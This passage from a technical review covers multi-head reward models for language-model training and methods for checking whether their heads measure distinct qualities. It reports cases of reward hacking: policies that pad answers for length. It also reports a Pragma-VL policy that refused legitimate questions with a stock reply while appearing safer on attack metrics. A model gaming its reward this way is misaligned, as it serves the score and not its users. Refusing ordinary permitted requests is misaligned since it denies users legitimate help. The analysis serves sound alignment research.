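Verbosity is subtracted because most heads gave higher scores to wordier answers. Each $\lambda_k$ is set so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The gate is trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss while everything else stays fixed. It can give safety a large weight on a dangerous request and a small one on a mathematics problem. But nobody labels which dimensions matter for a prompt, so the weights are those that best predict people's choices. If two heads give nearly the same scores, the way the gate divides weight between them is arbitrary.

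RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. ArmoRM reached 89.0 on it, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat (65.1 to 76.8). Some of the gain may come from the extra data, and the test doesn't measure how well a policy trained on the scores would perform.

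Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, went further and dropped most dimensions altogether on each prompt. Their reward model, VL-MDR, scores answers to questions about images on 21 dimensions, such as object counting, privacy and geometry. One head reads the prompt and predicts how relevant each dimension is, and the model keeps the top three. Another reads the prompt and gives each dimension an importance $u_k$, and a third reads the answer and gives it a score $s_k$. With $m_k=1$ for the three selected dimensions and 0 for the rest,

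$$\alpha_k=\frac{m_k e^{u_k}}{\sum_j m_j e^{u_j}},\qquad R(x,y)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k).$$

The loss is the sum of three equally weighted terms. The first is a cross-entropy term that trains the relevance head on labels for which dimensions apply. The second is a ranking term for each labelled dimension, $\max(0,\ 0.3-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the better answer's score minus the other's. If the answers are labelled as tied, the ranking term is $\Delta^2$ instead. The third applies the same ranking term to the overall reward. Training these heads also updates the language part of the backbone, unlike training ArmoRM's heads.

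Three large models supplied the dimension labels. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if all three models agreed with the original label on which answer was better, which left 321,000 of 414,000 pairs. This removes a lot of noise, but not the mistakes that all three models share. Object location has about 160,000 labels and code reasoning about 1,000, so some heads will be far less reliable than others.

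VL-MDR got 73.06 percent of pairs right on VL-RewardBench, against 72.98 percent for a single-score reward model of the same size. It was better on reasoning (69.1 against 60.9) and worse on hallucination (75.2 against 79.8). Since the overall gain is so small, the main argument for the design is that people can see why an answer got its score. Hard selection also creates a problem in training, because leaving out half the answer doesn't lower the reward when coverage is not among the three dimensions selected for that prompt.

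### Heads that classify

A head can also predict a category. *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) uses three heads, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each assigns probabilities to several levels of intensity. Each head is trained with the usual classification loss, $-\log P_k(\text{true level})$.

The purpose is to let users ask for a level. A prompt to the policy might request helpfulness at level 5 and say nothing about honesty. The reward model sees the prompt without this request, and the reward is

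$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} m_k\,\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $p_k$ is head $k$'s output for the requested level, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the running mean and standard deviation of that output, and $m_k$ is 1 if the prompt mentions the dimension and 0 otherwise. An answer earns reward for hitting the requested level, which need not be the highest. Dividing by the standard deviation puts heads with different numbers of levels on a common scale.

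Reward models were much less accurate when the levels were finer. A 7-billion-parameter model picked the right level 92 percent of the time with the coarsest levels and 29 percent with the finest. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 96 and 38 percent. Part of the drop is inevitable, because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more levels. But the loss also ignores the order of the levels, so being off by one level isn't penalized any less than being off by several.

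*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) uses larger heads. The goal was a policy that asks good questions about research papers, as a peer reviewer should. Experts marked questions as pass or fail on effort (answering takes real thought), evidence (the question points to specific content) and grounding (the question is anchored in the paper). The reward model keeps a 20-billion-parameter language model frozen and pools its internal states over the last 50 tokens of its output. Each head is a small transformer that cuts the pooled vector into segments, processes them together and classifies the result. Training minimizes the sum of the three heads' cross-entropy losses. The reward is the number of criteria the question passes, from 0 to 3, however narrowly it passes each one.

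Training on 572 labelled examples took less than half an hour on one graphics processor. The heads were right 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 to 67 percent for simpler heads on the same pooled states. Training the backbone as well gave 73 percent. GPT-5, prompted as a judge, was right 53 percent of the time.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most questions fail. In the human evaluation, the average pass rates across reviewers and three language models were about 29 percent for effort, 18 for evidence and 29 for grounding. If the test questions had a similar mix, a model that always answered "fail" would be right about 75 percent of the time. The policy trained on this reward scored 0.66 out of 3 with human graders, against 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.57 for human reviewers. It did slightly better than its starting point, Qwen3-32B, on five of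 six general tests of reasoning, comprehension and writing. But Sharma and colleagues compared these two models' questions only by the reward model's scores, which rose from 0.28 to 0.55. Because training optimised that score, the rise is weak evidence that the questions improved.

### A head to throw away

People tend to prefer longer answers, so policies learn to pad. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model one head for quality and one for length, then discarded the length head before reinforcement learning. They trained the two together with the loss

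$$-\log\sigma\big(r^Q_c+r^L_c-r^Q_r-r^L_r\big)+|\rho(r^Q,\ell)|-\rho(r^L,\ell)+|w_Q\cdot w_L|.$$

The subscripts $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected answers, $\ell$ is an answer's length in tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The loss includes each correlation twice, once for chosen answers and once for rejected ones. The first term trains the two heads to predict people's choices together. The next two push the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. The last makes the heads' weight vectors perpendicular. Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would also satisfy this term, so the method normalises the weights.

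Length required no new labeling, because a program can count tokens. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. With GPT-4 as judge, for answers of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on the quality head did better at any given length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even one with a tuned length penalty. In a small study, eight students also preferred the quality-head policies' answers at matched lengths.

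The quality head still favoured longer answers. People chose the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. The quality head agreed with them in 82.4 percent of those cases, but in only 45.4 percent of the cases where they chose the shorter answer. Overall, it favoured the longer answer in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary reward model. Its scores no longer correlated with length across answers to different prompts, but most of its preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt remained. That preference matters more for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt.

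### Training ratings and preferences together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put a preference head and several attribute heads on one backbone and trained everything at once. The loss of their model, SMORM, is the sum of the two standard ones:

$$-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(w_S\cdot[h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)]\big)+\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^{\top}h(x,y)-s\big\|^2.$$

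The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and answers, which helps because comparisons are plentiful and good ratings are scarce. HelpSteer2, one of the few collections with careful human ratings, has about 20,000 rated answers. UltraFeedback has 240,000, but GPT models rated them. A small reward model trained on HelpSteer2 alone scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on UltraFeedback (55.8 against 50.6).

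After training, a developer can use the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or a mixture. The preference head alone did about as well as the mixture, and Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why. All the heads are linear functions of the same vector, so the attribute heads' weights can be split into a part that points in the same direction as the preference head's weights and a remainder. The first part contributes a multiple of the preference score. The remainder contributes a bounded amount, provided the vectors themselves are bounded. The average attribute score therefore satisfies

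$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k(x,y)\ \ge\ c\,r_S(x,y)-\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is positive if the attribute ratings, taken together, rise with the preference score. A higher preference score thus guarantees a higher floor under the average. The guarantee is weak if $\varepsilon$ is large, and it covers only the average. Reasoning can get worse as long as coverage makes up for it.

A second theorem uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Labels for an additional head can add information about the shared backbone but never remove any, so with enough data both kinds of head should have smaller errors than if trained alone. The proof assumes that one backbone can serve all the heads without bias. With a small backbone or few labels, training the heads together may instead require conflicting changes to the backbone.

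To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one collection of comparisons, then optimised against them on prompts from another. A separate 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. They used only ratings for answers that also appeared in the comparison data, so SMORM had more labels but no extra answers. The gold score kept rising during optimisation against SMORM, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling for n up to 405. Averaging separately trained preference and attribute models worked with PPO, but with best-of-n it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was too weak. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking, although SMORM still did better.

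ODIN was one of the competing methods in the small-model test. Its gold score rose modestly under best-of-n and fell under PPO, from which Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing only length bias does not prevent reward hacking. The conclusion is fair, though ODIN did not try to remove other shortcuts. The gold model was also trained on human preferences, so it may itself favour long answers and give lower scores to a policy that stopped padding. Zhang and colleagues also object that ODIN trains both heads with the Bradley–Terry loss and so cannot use detailed ratings. ODIN in fact applies that loss to the sum of the heads, but they are right about the ratings.

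Joint training also improved accuracy. With 400,000 comparisons, the preference head's accuracy rose from 73.4 to 83.2 percent on one unfamiliar test set and from 71.2 to 73.4 on another. The attribute heads gained more, with their average rising from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench in one configuration. However, RewardBench tests only whether that average is higher for the answer that is better overall, so the score would also have risen if joint training had made every attribute head a copy of the preference head.

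### One head, two stages or all at once

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three designs by training a policy on each. The task was to answer questions about images, some of them dangerous. GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2. It also chose weights for the two, from (1, 0) for an innocent question to (0, 1) for a request for something explicitly dangerous. The weighted sum of the ratings, with some adjustment of the weights for disagreement between repeated ratings, was the target score. All three reward models used the same data and the same 7-billion-parameter backbone:

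- The single-head model predicts only the weighted score.
- The sequential model first learns a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head. Training then freezes these and the backbone, and fits a small network that turns the two scores into one.
- The parallel model learns helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score at the same time, with a head for each.

The parallel model's loss resembles SMORM's:

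$$-(1-\lambda)\log\sigma\big(r_w(x,y_c)-r_w(x,y_r)\big)+\lambda\,\big\|(r_{\text{help}},r_{\text{harm}},r_w)-s\big\|^2,$$

with $r_w$ for the weighted score and equal weight on the two terms. On held-out pairs whose target scores differed by at least 2, the single-head model ranked 79.1 percent correctly, the sequential model 85.5 and the parallel model 96.3.

Wen and colleagues then ran GRPO with each reward model, sampling 32 answers per prompt. The table's helpful and harmless figures are the percentage of decided comparisons that the trained policy won against the original model. GPT-4o judged the comparisons. The last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.

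| Test | Original model | Single head | Sequential | Parallel | Parallel, without prior risk training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V, helpful | 50.0 | 13.9 | 51.4 | 62.7 | 58.5 |
| BeaverTails-V, harmless | 50.0 | 29.1 | 52.6 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| SPA-VL, helpful | 50.0 | 8.0 | 38.4 | 87.2 | 67.6 |
| SPA-VL, harmless | 50.0 | 29.1 | 48.3 | 87.9 | 53.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, helpful | 50.0 | 9.3 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 47.8 |
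| MM-SafetyBench, harmless | 50.0 | 24.8 | 53.3 | 59.0 | 59.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, successful attacks (lower is better) | 48.8 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
| SIUO, effective answers | 92.2 | 46.7 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| SIUO, safe answers | 38.8 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 63.5 | 59.9 |

The policy trained on the single head came to refuse dangerous and legitimate questions with much the same stock reply, without explaining the risk. These refusals made attacks succeed less often than against the original model, so the policy would have looked better if judged only by the attack success rate.

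The rating guide suggests how this could happen. An unexplained refusal gets 0 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, so it ranks above a harmful answer to a dangerous question but below almost any useful answer to an innocent one. A reward model that confuses the two kinds of question may reward refusals on both. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They had also replaced some rejected answers in the training data (10 percent according to the main text, 15 according to the appendix) with formulaic outputs from a single-head model. If all three designs used the same data, the single-head policy came to give formulaic answers despite examples meant to prevent them.

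The parallel column is identical to the results of the complete Pragma-VL system, whose policy first had extra training in recognising risks in images. The paper doesn't say whether the other two policies had this training. The policy in the last column didn't, and it still beats the sequential design on seven of the nine measures, but most of the advantage on harmlessness in SPA-VL disappears.

The sequential design also had a disadvantage unrelated to the order of training, because its final network receives the two scores but not the prompt. An answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness should get a final score of 2 on an innocent question and −1 on a dangerous one, but this network has to give it the same score on both. ArmoRM also trains its gate after its heads, but the gate takes the prompt as input. Wen and colleagues also prove that parallel training has smaller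 errors than sequential training. The proof assumes that the second stage changes parameters learned in the first, whereas their own sequential model froze them.

The experiment is still good evidence that the extra supervision helped. The parallel model learned from three numbers per answer and the single-head model from one, and the resulting policies differ too much for the risk training to explain. But GRPO used only $r_w$, so the helpfulness and harmlessness heads affected the policy only through the backbone they had helped to train. The experiment therefore can't show that a policy keeps dimensions apart when it learns from separate scores. It also covers only one backbone and two dimensions, and GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the verdicts. Reasoning and coverage might behave differently, since no simple reply does well on either of them the way a refusal does well on safety.

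### Ensemble heads and separate models

A reward model's heads can all score the same dimension. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trains three linear heads on the same overall preferences and uses the lowest score, $\hat r=\min_k r_k$. The heads differ because they start from different random weights. When their scores for an answer diverge, the answer is probably unlike the training data, and taking the minimum discourages the policy from producing answers that only one head scores highly.

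Suppose three heads give an answer scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the heads are an ensemble, all estimating the answer's overall quality, the disagreement means that the reward model is unsure how good the answer is. If the heads form a score profile, which is meant to show differences between reasoning, conclusion and coverage, the same scores may mean that the answer is well argued and correct but incomplete, with no uncertainty about any of the three.

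With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the three heads led to about the same gold score as three complete reward models, while using much less memory and training time. The heads can still share errors because they have the same labels and backbone. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to mistakes. They suspect this was because of the summarisation tasks used in that work.

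A separate reward model for each dimension avoids the shared backbone. Zhang, Jiang and Yang describe two ways to use these models. The simpler is to add their scores with fixed weights and train one policy on the sum, which means training again whenever the weights change. In the other, Rewarded Soups, developers train one policy with each reward model, then average the policies' parameters, $\theta=\sum_k\lambda_k\theta_k$. This avoids adding different scores together during training, but requires a training run for every dimension.

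### Costs, labels and shared errors

| Design | Large models to run per answer | Labels needed | Where shared errors come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads and a gate (ArmoRM) | One | Ratings on each dimension, and comparisons for the gate | What the frozen backbone left out |
| Transformer heads (IntelliAsk) | One, which also generates text | Pass-or-fail labels on each dimension | What the frozen backbone left out |
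| Classifying heads (MOSLIM) | One | A level on each dimension | The shared backbone and the raters |
| Selected dimensions (VL-MDR) | One | Relevant dimensions, and comparisons on each and overall | The shared backbone and the three model judges |
| Joint training (SMORM, parallel Pragma-VL) | One | Ratings and comparisons | Shortcuts in either kind of label, passed on through the backbone |
| Quality and length heads (ODIN) | One | Comparisons | Any shortcut other than length |
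| Ensemble heads | One | Comparisons | Almost everything |
| Separate reward models | One per dimension | Labels for each dimension | Common raters or a common starting model |

Computing needs rarely decide the choice between the shared-backbone designs. The heads add little computation, and even Pragma-VL's reward model, which adapts the backbone, took only about 20 hours to train on eight processors. Labels cost more, and joint training can reduce that cost. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter SMORM both averaged 90.4 on RewardBench's four main categories, although ArmoRM's heads were trained on 585,000 rated samples and SMORM's on 20,000. SMORM also used 80,000 comparisons, which are easier to collect than ratings.

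If one rater fills in every score, even separate networks will each learn that rater's bias. Someone building heads for reasoning, conclusion and coverage might therefore pay for separate raters before separate networks. A frozen backbone is then the cheapest place to start. If its heads are too inaccurate, joint training is the obvious next step, but it requires testing each head against labels for its own dimension, because the overall ranking could also improve if the heads became more alike.

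## Whether the heads measure different things

Developers can check whether three heads measure different things by scoring a few thousand answers and computing the correlations between the heads' scores. High correlations are common and have three possible causes, only one of which is harmless.

Good qualities may occur together in real answers. Strong language models tend to write answers that are well reasoned, correct and thorough, and weak ones tend to write answers that are none of these, so even perfect heads would give correlated scores. This correlation is harmless because each head still responds to its own quality. If a policy later learns to write thorough but badly reasoned answers, its coverage score will rise and its reasoning score will fall.

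Raters may also let their overall impression influence every specific rating, which is called the halo effect. Suppose a grader who likes an answer's style adds half a point to each of its scores for reasoning, conclusion and coverage. All three heads trained on those scores will then reward style, and more scores from the same grader won't correct this. A policy can then raise all three scores by changing only its style.

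Finally, even if the labels are right, the backbone may represent the qualities so similarly that linear heads can't separate them. This can happen when reasoning and coverage always rise together in the training answers, because the labels then don't train the backbone to distinguish them. The heads may fail on the first policy whose answers are strong in one quality but weak in the other.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive a bound that shows what shared errors cost. Each criterion $k$ in a rubric favours the better of two answers by an average of $\mu_k$, and the rest of its verdict is error. With weights $w$ and with $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the errors, the chance that the weighted total favours the worse answer is at most

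$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}\right).$$

If $m$ criteria are equally good and equally weighted, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, together they are only as informative as $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent criteria. Three criteria are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones at $\rho=0.5$ and 1.07 at $\rho=0.9$. Agreement that arises only because every criterion favours the better answer doesn't lower this number, since $\rho$ measures only the correlation between errors. Shen and colleagues adjust the weights to allow for correlation, which raised a GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 70.0 to 73.3 percent on 350 difficult pairs. But they estimate the correlations without knowing which answers are better, so the adjustment also discounts criteria that agree because they favour the better answer.

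### The effective number of dimensions

A single figure, the participation ratio, can summarise a whole table of correlations. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of the standardised scores along a set of perpendicular directions:

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

Take three heads with the same correlation $r$ between each pair. One eigenvalue is $1+2r$, for the direction in which all three scores rise together. The other two are $1-r$ each, for the differences between heads. The eigenvalues add up to 3 and their squares to $3+6r^2$, so

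$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{3+6r^2}.$$

The formula gives 3 dimensions at $r=0$, 2 at $r=0.5$ and about 1.15 at $r=0.9$, where the shared direction accounts for 2.8 of the 3 units of variance. For $K$ heads, it is $K/(1+(K-1)r^2)$.

Some judges give scores that are close to one-dimensional. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) audited language models that judge answers criterion by criterion for the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark, and found correlations above 0.93 for most criteria. Five criteria that all correlate with one another at 0.93 amount to 1.12 dimensions. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a related measure to track redundancy between rewards while a policy trains.

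A high participation ratio does not prove quality, since three heads that output random numbers would score the maximum of 3. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models rate medical answers in three Indian languages for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to capture 95 percent of the variance in the ratings. The count was four for the human ratings and three or fewer for 11 of the 14 models. Yet a model's count barely predicted how well its ratings matched the human ones (a correlation of 0.12), because a judge's scores can vary in ways that people's ratings do not.

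Even when the ratio is low, the differences between heads can be real. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people's ratings of AI models on seven attributes were strongly correlated, but participants who cared about a particular attribute still gave higher ratings to the models that other participants had found strong on it. The coefficient was 0.93, and it averaged −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute. So when heads correlate at $r=0.9$, the small part of the variance that separates them could be mostly noise or mostly information, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

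### The halo effect in ratings

The human ratings in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which several reward models are trained on, illustrate how hard it is to find the cause of a correlation. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table compares the correlations in these ratings with those in the first HelpSteer collection. The last column gives the agreement between raters as weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

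| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the changes in the top two rows to the better models that wrote the newer answers. Nearly all of those answers were coherent, so whether they helped depended mostly on correctness. A correlation therefore depends on the answers as well as the raters, and it can change when a policy improves.

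Helpfulness and correctness together make up only 1.06 effective dimensions in HelpSteer2. Much of the overlap is genuine, because a wrong answer seldom helps anyone, but some of it is probably halo. Raters agreed at about 0.79 on each of the two attributes. If different people had rated them, that much disagreement would have capped the correlation at about 0.92 for averages of three ratings, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that the same people made the same errors on both. (This is a rough estimate, since it treats kappa as a measure of reliability.)

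In the theory behind SMORM, the jointly trained reward model described earlier, Zhang and colleagues assume that errors in attribute labels correlate positively with errors in preference labels.

Measuring halo directly requires an estimate of each answer's true quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) preregistered hypotheses and then had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on the five skills of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Sunkavalli estimated each essay's quality with a Rasch model, which predicts each score from that quality, the judge's severity and the skill's difficulty. The paper measures halo as the average correlation, across skills, between the parts of a judge's scores that the Rasch model does not predict.

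The language-model judges' raw scores on different skills had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, equivalent to 2.6 and 1.4 dimensions respectively if all pairs correlate equally. The human scores had an average correlation of 0.64, or 1.9 dimensions. After the Rasch model removed the effect of the essays' overall quality, the judges' average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for the trained raters Sunkavalli used, who scored two sets of English essays. The language models therefore seemed more prone to halo than people, but the difference exceeded the registered margin of 0.10 by only 0.016.

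That comparison mixed two exams, two languages and two rubrics. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| English essays | Halo of the judges, range (median) | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. The human figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when the Rasch model contained only human scores. They probably jumped when the judges' scores were added because the model gives each essay a single quality, which then came mostly from the 11 judges. If a human liked an essay more than the judges did, the unexplained parts of that human's scores all rose together, and honest disagreement counted as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved,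 and admits that a negative first result might not have prompted the second check.

*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) also suggests that language models don't always blur dimensions more than people do. When people rated feedback to students, their scores on process and self-regulation correlated closely with their scores on the other teaching qualities, but the correlation was weaker in a language model's ratings.

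Other experiments show halo more directly by changing an irrelevant detail. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) told language models that a famous investor, a famous entrepreneur or an unknown person backed a business model. The famous names shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), people ranked AI images with more attractive faces higher, and reward models had the same bias. The bias was weaker for questions about image fidelity than for questions about aesthetic preference, so narrow questions may reduce halo.

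Asking about one dimension at a time also seems to help. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each skill in a separate request, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. The test was exploratory and used only one exam, but separate requests are the best-supported remedy here. They are also affordable. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report that splitting the requests raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests.

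Using a different language model for each dimension is less promising because the models' errors overlap. On a sample of HelpSteer2 answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found an average agreement of 0.66 among four judges but only 0.31 between the judges and the human labels. The labels also contain errors, and the judges may all apply the scale more strictly than the human labelers did. Still, developers can't assume that judges from different companies make independent mistakes.

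### What the backbone represents

Better labels don't help a head if the backbone has merged the dimensions. Researchers can test for this by probing, in which they freeze the reward model and train a small classifier to predict a label from the backbone's vector $h$. If the classifier succeeds on new answers, the vector contains the information needed to predict that label. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six such tasks, one for harmlessness and one for each of the five HelpSteer attributes.

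With two classes per task, the best of 16 reward models averaged 79.6 percent. That model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 90.9 percent on harmlessness but 72.6 percent on correctness. The much smaller RM-Gemma-2B did slightly better on correctness (74.5 percent) but scored 54.5 percent on harmlessness, little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to capture several dimensions at once.

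Some of the high scores may mean little. Five reward models got exactly 90.9 percent on complexity, which would happen if each classifier always gave the most common label. Good scores on two tasks also don't prove that the backbone separates them. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.85 in the original HelpSteer ratings, so a single direction in $h$ could serve both classifiers. Low scores are easier to interpret. A linear head on a frozen backbone, as in ArmoRM, is itself a probe, so it can't measure a dimension that probes can't find.

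Another approach is to let the preference data determine the dimensions. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 550,000 pairs of answers through a frozen backbone and, for each pair, took the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected answers. They found the principal components of these differences, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Each direction becomes the weight vector of a head, with no labels needed beyond the original choices. A backbone with vectors of length 4,096 yields 4,096 heads.

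Luo and colleagues motivate this with an approximation. Training a head $w$ on comparisons maximises $\mathbb{E}\log\sigma(w\cdot z)-\lambda\|w\|^2$. They assume that the differences average zero and that $w\cdot z$ is small, so that $1-\sigma(w\cdot z)\approx\tfrac12+c\,(w\cdot z)$. At the maximum,

$$c\,\Sigma w=2\lambda w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $z$, and so $w$ should be a principal component. They call the link approximate, but it is weaker than that. The constant $c$ is $-\tfrac14$, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w=0$. Setting the average difference to zero removes the consistent gap between chosen and rejected answers, which is what a head normally learns from.

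The case for the method therefore depends on its results. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, the first component was about as accurate overall as an ordinary trained head (73.5 against 73.3 percent on RewardBench). Later components did much better on particular qualities. Component 9 picked the better answer for humour 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for the trained head. Luo and colleagues used the test data to choose the best of 100 components, which inflates the method's scores, but luck alone is very unlikely to produce 96 percent on more than 80 examples.

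Principal components are uncorrelated across the pairs used to compute them. Perpendicular weights alone, as in ODIN, don't guarantee this. But uncorrelated heads may not match the qualities people care about. If reasoning and coverage scores have equal variance and a positive correlation, their principal components are their sum and their difference, so neither component measures reasoning or coverage alone. In the experiment, component 9 was also joint best for user-friendliness, so it wasn't a pure measure of humour.

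Researchers can also look at how the reward model computes its score. Because the head is linear, the score is an exact sum of contributions from the backbone's components, two in each layer. Listing these contributions is called linear attribution. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the ten largest contributors across several kinds of answer pair, such as pairs about safety and pairs about correctness. The sets overlapped by 82 to 100 percent for Skywork, a reward model with a single score, but by only 43 to 67 percent for ArmoRM, which has 19 heads. This looks like evidence that ArmoRM uses different components for different dimensions.

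Nadaf's main finding undermines that reading. To test what a component does, Nadaf copied its activity from the worse answer into the model's run on the better one and measured the change in score. If attribution identified the important components, those with the largest contributions would also cause the largest changes. The average rank correlation between contribution and change was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, the last layer made the largest contribution but had almost no effect when swapped, while the first layer had the largest effect. Later layers can compensate for one another, but no layer can compensate for a change to the first. Nadaf tested only one answer pair for each of three dimensions in each model, so the exact correlations are unreliable. Even so, a list of contributions is poor evidence that a reward model keeps its dimensions separate.

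### Pairs that differ on one dimension

A sharper test is to change one quality of an answer, leave the others alone and see which heads respond. It works even when the qualities always go together in natural answers. For reasoning, conclusion and coverage, suitable edits might be:

| Edit | Score that should change | Scores that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replace iron with copper throughout the earlier argument that iron is magnetic because all metals are | Conclusion | Reasoning, coverage |
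| Replace a valid step with an irrelevant one, keeping the conclusion and all required points | Reasoning | Conclusion, coverage |
| Replace a required point that the argument doesn't use with filler of the same length | Coverage | Reasoning, conclusion |

Reversing only the last sentence of an answer would not separate the conclusion from the reasoning, because the reasons would no longer support the new conclusion and the reasoning score should fall too.

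In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed an early version of this test with 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one aspect of a text. They checked the effects of the edits with human annotations and found that language models confused the criteria they were supposed to judge separately.

Writing such pairs by hand is slow, and language models that rewrite answers tend to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. Suppose they want to know how much a reward model favours positive film reviews. GPT-4o turns a negative review positive but also fixes its typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the two effects. They therefore have GPT-4o turn the positive version negative again and compare the two rewrites, neither of which has typos. For an answer $y$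 without the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite that adds the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ one that removes it. Averaging over many answers gives the effect on the reward. Doing this for every quality and every head gives a table of effects, which should be large where the quality matches the head and close to zero elsewhere.

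The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but not for coverage, since adding a point makes an answer longer and removing one makes it shorter. A reward model that rewards only length would then appear to reward coverage. The method also assumes that the side effects and the attribute contribute to the reward without interacting.

A head that never responds to any edit will still pass the half of the test that uses irrelevant edits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure both how often a judge keeps its verdict after an irrelevant edit and how often it changes its verdict after a relevant one. They prove that neither rate limits the other. Their seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and three human annotators determined which edits should alter the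 verdict. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of irrelevant edits but changed them after 31.9 percent of relevant ones. They changed their verdicts after 44.5 percent of edits that extended a claim to a new domain and 21.0 percent of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

Chen and colleagues also planned to pad the claims with extra words as an irrelevant edit, but dropped the idea because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the longer versions claimed more. Tests of a coverage head will face the same difficulty, because readers may disagree about whether added text is filler or a new point.

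## What adding the scores together removes

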